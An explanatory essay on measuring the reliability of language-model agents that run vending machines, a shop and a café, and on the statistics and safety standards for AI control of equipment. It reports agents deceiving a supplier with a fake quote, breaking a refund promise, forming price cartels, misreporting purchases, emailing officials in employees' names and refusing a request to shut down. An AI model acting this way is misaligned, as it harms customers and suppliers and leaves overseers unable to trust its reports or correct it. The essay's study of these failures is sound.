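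Like the models that flipped in the BioBlue runs, these agents rarely recovered. One exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which declared the business a failure but, more than 800 messages later, noticed the date of a delivery email and started selling again.

### Breakdowns and a full memory

Each prompt contained only the last 30,000 tokens of the history, so earlier messages dropped out once this memory was full, although the agent could save notes and look them up. Backlund and Petersson concluded that a full memory could not explain the breakdowns by itself, because across nine models the correlation between the average day on which a model's memory filled up and the average day on which its sales stopped was only 0.17.

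That correlation is fragile, since it rises to 0.81 when Gemini 2.0 Pro is excluded. That model's average and worst results are identical, which suggests that they come from a single run. The results for individual models are better evidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8 on average, 24 days before its memory was full, so it hadn't lost any information yet. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled up. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

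Forgetting may still have contributed in some cases. For three Gemini models, sales stopped between two and six days after the memory filled up. A longer context window might help such a model, but it wouldn't prevent the mistake about deliveries.

### A harder simulation

Vending-Bench 2 lasts a full simulated year. According to Epoch AI, it adds adversarial suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the money in the agent's account at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, so hoarding stock no longer helps.

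Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000 in the year. This target is calculated, not based on a person's performance in the simulation. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives year-end balances of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. The highest balance is about 13% of the target.

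Claude Opus 5 later averaged $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), but in a different version of the test, where three models ran competing machines and could email each other. Competitors can take customers away or agree to keep prices high, so the figure isn't comparable with the solo scores.

A high balance can also come from conduct an owner wouldn't accept. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then decided not to pay it. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper quote that didn't exist. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. A real shop could be sued for such conduct long after the good sales figures came in, so anyone who chooses a model by its score should also read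 its emails.

### The office shop

In the first simulation, a formula determined whether customers bought anything. Customers in the first live trial could talk to the agent, and this turned out to be its main weakness. For this 2025 trial, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices and answered employees on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs filled the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler.

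The shop lost money. Employees talked the agent into discounts and free items, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It agreed to end its discount codes, then offered them again within days. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

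On 31 March, the agent cited a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It stopped claiming to be human only after it wrote in its notes about a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. Anthropic couldn't explain what set off the confusion or how the agent recovered.

By August 2025, seven machines in various offices had sold more than $14,000 of goods. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention", according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In one promotion, Claude Sonnet 4 sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let them pay the $1,000 from that same credit. It also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1.

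Most of these losses were never realized. After someone questioned the promotion's finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders. In another case, a human reviewer stopped an email asking MIT to license its algorithms to the vending business. A fair record of the agents' reliability has to count mistakes that people caught as failures, because the owner of an unattended shop would have had to pay for them.

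### What improved in the second phase

The office shop did much better later in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared by the end of the second phase, when the business had machines in three cities. The agent had moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for each item, and could collect payment before ordering.

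According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required the agent to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. Prices went up and waits became longer, but the quotes were more realistic.

A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was introduced, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same weaknesses. Such a supervisor is therefore a weak check, and an owner would do better with ordinary software that blocks any sale below cost.

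The customers, Anthropic's employees, had also started to lose interest in pressing the agent for deals, which made the shop easier to run. Because the model, tools, prompts and customers' behavior all changed at once, it's impossible to tell from the profit figures how much each change contributed.

The agents remained easy to mislead. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. The shop's agent accepted the claim and eventually announced that a member of staff had won the job.

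Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the set-ups from both phases. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that the reporters talked a machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. A machine that sells well to one group of customers can still fail with another group that is determined to get free goods.

### The store in San Francisco

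Andon Labs later signed a three-year lease for a shop in San Francisco. An agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, received $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the products, prices and opening hours and hired the staff. By August 2026 the store had made sales but no profit (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

That dismissal shows how a long-running agent can lose track of its own rules. Luna had written an attendance policy but later stopped applying it. It gave warnings and extra training to an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but took no further action. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

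### The café in Stockholm

Press reports cover Andon Labs' café in Stockholm for most of 2026. An agent called Mona, which initially ran on Google's Gemini, handled the permits, hiring, suppliers and stock, while baristas made the coffee.

| Time | The café's finances |
|---|---|
| First two weeks after opening in mid-April | Sales of 44,000 kronor, about $4,700 |
| Mid-May | Sales of $5,700 since opening, more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget spent |
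| June | 18,486 kronor left of 300,000 |
| November | Still no profit, and fewer than ten purchases on most days |

The early reports were enthusiastic. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes two deals Mona made in the first weeks. A customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it. If the sales figure includes both payments, they make up more than a quarter of it. The café still had to make the 300 coffees, and neither deal was likely to recur every fortnight.

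The spending figures are also easy to misread. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Landymore (2026) notes that Andon Labs attributed much of the early spending to setting up the café. The loss of 281,514 kronor reported in Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) is measured from 15 March, a month before the café opened. The May and June reports also give different starting sums, $21,000 and about $28,000, so the difference between their balances doesn't show what the café lost in between.

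By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 to see how differently it would run the business. A barista told Nextgov/FCW that Gemini had been more flexible, while GPT-5.5 checked the stock down to the box. Even so, Mona had not ordered any cinnamon buns, and most of the menu was unavailable on the day of the visit.

The change of model was not a fair test of either one, because GPT-5.5 took over a café with little money left, supplies that Gemini had chosen, and less novelty value than it had in April. In November the café was still losing money. Tuutti (2026) adds in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that on many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

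### Which losses came from the controller

Some of Mona's errors would be errors in any café. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. PYMNTS reports that Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. Mona also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours and sent emails to city officials in the names of two employees.

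Landymore reports that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects the over-ordering happened because earlier orders had dropped out of the context window. If so, the problem lies partly in the harness and is easy to fix. Software could keep a list of open orders and current stock and include it in every prompt, much as Anthropic's agent could always see what it had paid for its goods. The list would not correct other errors, such as the model's failure to account for eggs needing a stove.

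Less memorable errors may have cost the café more. The ten orders wasted $106 in delivery fees, while the café had lost the equivalent of about $26,000 by June. Without a breakdown of rent, wages, equipment and waste, nobody outside Andon Labs can tell how much of that loss better ordering would have prevented.

Low demand was a separate problem. The café is on a quiet street and opens from 11:00 to 17:00, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*, so it misses people who buy coffee on the way to work. By November, it had fewer than ten purchases on most days. Ten purchases at, for example, 80 kronor each would bring in 800 kronor, or about 133 kronor per opening hour, which could not cover ingredients, wages and rent even with perfect ordering.

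But a manager can influence demand too, since customers may not come back to a café that has run out of most of its menu. An owner could use the table to help separate the causes.

| Problem | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders the same goods repeatedly | Earlier orders are missing from the prompt | Replay the same days with a list of open orders in every prompt |
| The agent gives goods away | The model gives in to customers | Put the same requests to another model in the same harness |
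| The agent stops applying a rule | The rule is in its notes, but it doesn't look it up | Have the harness insert the rule when it applies |
| Few people come in | Location, opening hours or fading novelty | Change the hours for a month and leave the rest alone |
| Customers don't return | Missing products or poor service | Compare return visits after days with a full menu and days without |

None of these live businesses had a similar one run by a person for comparison. A person with the same premises, budget and opening hours might also have lost money, or might have seen the problem in May and moved the opening time to 7:00. The café's record therefore shows that Mona failed to make a profit, but not that a human manager would have made one.

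The lack of a human baseline also weakens the favourable claims. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, said of the vending machine in Anthropic's office, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". Lichtenberg (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* but gives no human result for comparison.

A second café would be the best comparison, but it would be expensive. A cheaper option is to send an experienced manager the same sales and stock figures every evening and have them write an order without seeing the model's. After a few weeks, the owner can compare how much each set of orders would have wasted and how often the café would have run out of stock. This tests only ordering, but many of Mona's known errors were in ordering.

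### Handing over authority in stages

Petersson advises large companies to build a "shadow copy" of themselves, run by an AI in parallel with the real company, to see where the AI fails. An owner can extend this idea into four stages.

| Stage | What the model may do | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Write down what it would do, while a person runs the shop | Its orders waste no more and run out no more often than the person's |
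| Advisory use | Propose actions that a person approves one by one | The person rarely has to change a proposal |
| Limited authority | Place small, cancellable orders with approved suppliers | Supplier and bank records match its reports, and nobody has had to rescue it |
| Wider authority | Spend more, set prices or deal with customers, with one new power at a time | Each new power meets the same conditions before the next one |

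Shadow running costs little, but in its simplest form it is an open-loop test. Suppose the model would have ordered 60 rolls, the person ordered 40, and the café sold 35. The model's next prompt should show 25 rolls left over, but the real café has only 5. The shadow system therefore needs its own stock record, calculated from the model's orders and the real sales. This closes the loop for stock, but not for customers and suppliers, who never receive the model's messages. Real sales also don't measure full demand on days when the café sold out.

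The owner should test busy periods as well as ordinary days. About 25 journalists at Fortune sent requests to an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. The agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Petersson said that such agents handle a single task well but get overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

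**Advisory use.** Anthropic used a similar arrangement for purchases. The shop's agent had no access to a payment interface and had to check with a person before buying. A barista who approves orders would have noticed the eggs. But the person may get used to pressing "approve". To test for this, the owner can include an occasional wrong proposal, such as a duplicate order, and count how many the person catches. If the person misses most of them, a low rate of corrections is weak evidence that the model is reliable.

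In the **limited authority** stage, the model's actions change what happens next, so errors can build up for the first time. The stage has to last longer than the slowest important consequence takes to appear, such as the monthly supplier bill or the stock reaching its expiry date. The café's opening sales show that two good weeks are not enough. Before the model deals with the public, the owner should also invite people who will try hard to cheat it, rather than rely on colleagues who have lost interest.

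Giving the model one new power at a time makes it easier to find the cause when results get worse. A new model or a major change to the harness should go back to shadow running alongside the old version, because it is a new controller. At the café, the replacement model started handling real money without a shadow run.

The owner should write down the conditions for reducing or ending the model's authority before granting any, because each bad week is easy to excuse once the shop is open. Some events should end that authority immediately, such as the model sending an email in an employee's name or reporting a purchase that the supplier has no record of. Others can return the model to the previous stage. For example, after two duplicate orders in a week, a person could resume approving every order.

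Spending should have a separate limit that covers only the operating budget and leaves enough in reserve to pay staff and suppliers if the shop has to close. By mid-May, the café had spent more than three quarters of its budget. A rule requiring approval once half the total budget was gone would have applied earlier, but it would also have counted set-up costs. Andon Labs also protects the San Francisco staff by employing them directly with guaranteed pay, so their wages don't depend on Luna's decisions.

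An owner must be able to take back control without the agent's cooperation. When a Fortune journalist asked the agent to shut itself down and hand over to a person, it refused. The agent may be right to refuse a customer, but the owner has to be able to block its payment card and email account directly. The person who takes over also needs an up-to-date list of open orders, staff shifts and promises to customers. Mona once accepted an event for 150 guests without telling the staff, and without such a list, the person taking over might not learn of a booking like that until the guests arrived.

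## Deciding how much evidence is enough

An owner who gives a model authority in stages has to decide how many weeks without a failure justify the next stage. That number depends on the failure rate the owner can tolerate, so the owner has to set that rate first.

### Setting a target from the harm

No system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) therefore recommends that developers state each dependability claim explicitly. For a controller, the claim should specify a failure, the conditions it applies to, and how often the failure can be tolerated.

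Suppose a housing company wants a language model to run the heaters in 1,000 rooms. It accepts one cold night per room each winter, or about one failure per 5,000 room-hours. For overheating that could start a fire, it accepts one case in ten years across all the rooms, or about one per 88 million room-hours. The same controller could easily meet the target for cold nights and miss the one for overheating.

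A reliability target also needs a unit that suits the system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, recommend a failure rate per hour for a system that controls a dangerous process continuously. For an emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else goes wrong, they recommend the probability of failure on demand. A percentage without a unit is ambiguous. For example, Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) estimates that running critical infrastructure autonomously will require 99.9 to 99.999% reliability. If that means the percentage of decisions that are correct, and the controller makes one decision a minute, 99.9% allows a failure about every 17 hours and 99.999% allows one about every 69 days.

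Large fleets need strict reliability targets because a small risk per hour adds up across many machines and years. The limit for a critical system on a civil aircraft is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

### The rule of three

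Suppose each run fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, after n runs without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of sets of n runs. The rule also works for hours of continuous operation if the failure rate is constant.

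| Clean record | Failure rates it rules out |
|---|---|
| 5 runs | Above 45% |
| 3,000 runs | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 hours (34 years for a single unit) | Above one per 100,000 hours |

The first row uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/5), because the shortcut is too rough for five runs. Vending-Bench ran each model five times, so even if all five runs had been profitable, the model could still have a failure rate of almost half.

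A controller's true failure rate also has to be well below the target for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, the controller has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A test that allows some failures has to be longer. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the engineer needs about 4,700 runs if the test allows one failure and 6,300 if it allows two. The engineer has to choose the number of runs in advance, because extending the test after each failure until the result looks good makes the confidence figure meaningless.

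Repairing the controller after a failure resets the count of failure-free operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the system. Changing a prompt to prevent one bad command carries the same risk.

### Why testing alone is not enough

Littlewood and Strigini argue that testing can't establish very high reliability before a system enters service. They consider an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

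t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only even odds of running another 1,000. Even odds of running a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without failure, or about 114,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first and each later repair removes less risk. In data from one command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 time units after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th, less than a fourfold increase, while testing time grew nearly twelvefold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once per 5,000 years of execution.

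*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, does a similar calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

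That is the most favourable case, since it assumes no deaths. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing this would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so showing a 20% reduction in injuries would take 161 million miles. Frequent, minor failures are therefore much easier to measure than rare, severe ones.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that disagreements about which practices make systems safer are about how often accidents will happen, which is a question of probability. This is their answer to engineers who object that nobody can put a credible number on design faults and that demanding one encourages self-deception. They also say their argument doesn't set one numerical limit for all software. Engineers can justify a much stronger claim for a protection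 system with a few lines of code than for an air traffic control network.

### More units in parallel

Running many copies at once shortens the test. The 1,000 heated rooms would accumulate 300,000 hours in 12.5 days. But no controller would have run for longer than 12.5 days, so the test would miss any failure that appears only after a controller has accumulated a month of notes. A test in May would also miss failures that occur only in winter.

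Fleets have made the most progress in driving. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, reports 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives 271 million by September. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so the mileage alone doesn't establish the death rate.

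For the combined category, Waymo reports 94% fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By March it had recorded no such crashes in three cities, which it presents as a 100% reduction in each. The rule of three shows how much more weight some of these three results deserve than others. The table gives rates in serious crashes per million miles.

| | Miles driven | Human rate | Highest rate consistent with no crashes | Chance of no crashes at the human rate |
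|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.04% |
| Austin | 15.8 million | 0.17 | 0.19 | 7% |
| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 0.23 | 0.56 | 29% |

Only the Los Angeles record is long enough to show by itself that the cars did better than human drivers. The counts of zero serious crashes could also rise, because Waymo needs a police report to count a crash as serious and lists the severity as unknown until it has one.

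An independent comparison supports the overall result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, by IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million miles and finds that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Counting crashes of all kinds, they had 68% fewer overall but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was relatively small.

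Waymo's record shows that a large fleet can produce convincing evidence, although that evidence applies to a specialised driving system, not to language models in general. It also came from carrying passengers on public roads. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) acknowledges that accurate measurement may be impossible until a great many such cars are in use.

### Simulating rare events and using earlier evidence

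Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation, accelerated testing and pilot studies in addition to test driving. Simulation is most efficient when engineers concentrate on rare, dangerous situations and then correct for how seldom they occur. Suppose a thermometer gets stuck at an old reading on one day in 10,000. A test of 3,000 ordinary days has only a 26% chance of including such a day. An engineer can instead simulate 3,000 days that all include the fault. If the controller handles the fault every time, its failure rate on those days is below 1 in 1,000, so stuck thermometers cause a failure on fewer than one day in 10 million.

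The engineer still has to think of each fault, know how often it occurs, and test ordinary days as well. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the test software is correct, including the part that decides whether a run has passed. If that part never checks the air quality, even a million passed runs are not evidence that the air stays fresh.

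Engineers can also count evidence from before the test. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, this prior evidence is worth b hours of failure-free operation, and t₀ hours of failure-free testing raise the median time to failure to b + t₀. To claim a median of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, an engineer would need prior evidence worth 999,000 hours. Almost all of the claim would then depend on that evidence, which would need its own justification.

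A developer's track record rarely provides that much. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight dependable models from one provider, the estimated chance that the ninth is dependable would be 90%. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the ninth model resembles the others.

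Doubt about an expert's judgement also limits how reliable engineers can claim a system is. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that engineers should state both a claim and their confidence in it. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a shutdown system fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands. If the expert is wrong, the system might fail every time. The worst-case probability of failure on a given demand is then 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1%, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the expert is wrong.

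### Giving the safety target to a simpler part

The most practical solution is to design the plant so that its safety doesn't depend on the complicated component. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions in separate, simple subsystems, which is also the idea behind backup controllers.

Suppose the housing company fits each heater with an electrical cut-off that has its own temperature sensor. If the model causes overheating once in 10,000 hours and the cut-off fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed, a room overheats dangerously once in 100 million hours, which meets the target of 88 million.

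The evidence for the two parts can also be gathered in weeks. By the rule of three, the model needs 30,000 failure-free hours, which 30 test rooms can provide in six weeks. The cut-off needs 30,000 failure-free demands, which a test bench that triggers it once a minute can provide in 21 days. With 95% confidence in each limit, the engineer has at least 90% confidence that both hold. Showing that the model meets the same target without a cut-off would take all 1,000 rooms about 30 years.

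Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the cut-off is no more likely to fail when the model does, which would not be true if they shared a thermometer. Using a second complex program as the cut-off is also risky. Littlewood and Strigini report that programs written by separate teams fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. Two language models may well share even more weaknesses.

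The reliability that engineers can claim for simple software is also limited. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time of the 1993 paper, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By 2011, the proposed design for a new British reactor required its protection system to have a failure probability of one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini found this discouraging because methods of demonstrating reliability had not improved to match.

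### Why clean runs can count for less with a language model

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, that test conditions match real use, and that the controller does not change. All three are hard to guarantee with a language model.

When failures share a cause, the number of runs can overstate the evidence. Suppose an engineer has 3,000 clean runs, from 30 simulated days repeated 100 times each. If failures depend mostly on the day, for example because the model misreads a particular maintenance note, the repeats add almost nothing. Those 30 cases show only that the model fails on fewer than about 10% of days. Likewise, 1,000 rooms controlled by the same model and prompt may all fail on the first day of a school holiday. A report should therefore give the number of different situations as well as the number of runs.

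**Different conditions.** A failure rate describes a system in a particular environment. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Neubauer and colleagues give an example from building maintenance, where fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy at diagnosing faults in air-handling units from 29.5% to nearly 100%. The model also worked on data from air-handling units it had not seen, but chillers and other types of equipment required separate fine-tuning, so the accuracy figure for air-handling units did not apply to them.

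**Model updates.** The Princeton researchers warn that a provider's update can change a model's reliability in ways that accuracy scores don't show, and they recommend repeating the evaluation regularly.

Frequent updates limit what an owner can learn from live operation. If the provider replaces the model every six months, one heater runs for about 4,400 hours on each version. Even if it never fails in that time, the owner can rule out only failure rates above one per 1,460 hours, or one every two months. If none of the 1,000 rooms had a failure, the owner could rule out rates above one per 1.46 million hours, but that limit is still 60 times the overheating target.

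Evidence gathered before a model update can still be useful, but the owner needs a reason to think it applies to the new version. Running both versions on the same stored tests can reveal that the new one is worse, but the tests contain too few rare situations to show that it is equally safe in them. Keeping a fixed version avoids the problem for as long as the provider supports it, or indefinitely if the owner runs a downloaded model.

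As with a safety filter, most of the evidence for the cut-off still applies after the model is updated, but the owner still has to check how often the new model triggers it. If the new model causes overheating ten times as often, dangerous failures also become ten times as frequent, even though the cut-off hasn't changed.

### What official guidance and standards ask

The most direct official advice is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies from seven countries. Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, including building management systems.

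The agencies conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and that it can invent plausible but false information. By safety they mean preventing physical harm to people or property, so the advice doesn't rule out a language model that plans maintenance or suggests a set point. For AI that controls equipment directly, they recommend:

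- limiting active control without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them
- testing away from the live plant first, and later with real hardware connected
- setting thresholds of performance and safety below which the plant returns to a non-AI system
- asking first whether an established technology would do the job

The guidance is voluntary and gives no failure rate or number of test hours, but functional-safety standards set numerical targets. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The worse the consequences of a failure, the higher the level a system needs. The table gives the failure-rate limits for safety functions that operate continuously, and the number of failure-free hours that the rule of three would require for each.

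| Level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Clean hours needed | Years for a single unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | One per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | One per million hours | 3 million | 342 |
| SIL 3 | One per 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | One per 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 |

Developers aren't expected to reach these figures by testing alone, so the standard also recommends design and checking practices that become stricter at each level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the 2010 edition highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, although another part of it states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that the standard's users still didn't agree on what reliability an engineer could claim after following the recommended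 practices.

Language models fit these standards poorly. The Princeton researchers note that DO-178C, the standard for aviation software, requires deterministic behaviour, or the same output every time for the same input. CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that international AI standards have mostly addressed office and business computing. In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, but technical reports set no requirements. In March 2026, the Princeton researchers told NIST, the US standards institute, that adapting existing safety standards to AI agents would still fill a gap.

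In the meantime, the housing company can apply IEC 61508 to the cut-off and keep the language model out of the safety function. The model must then not be able to change the cut-off's temperature limit or disable the cut-off, because either ability would make it part of the safety function.
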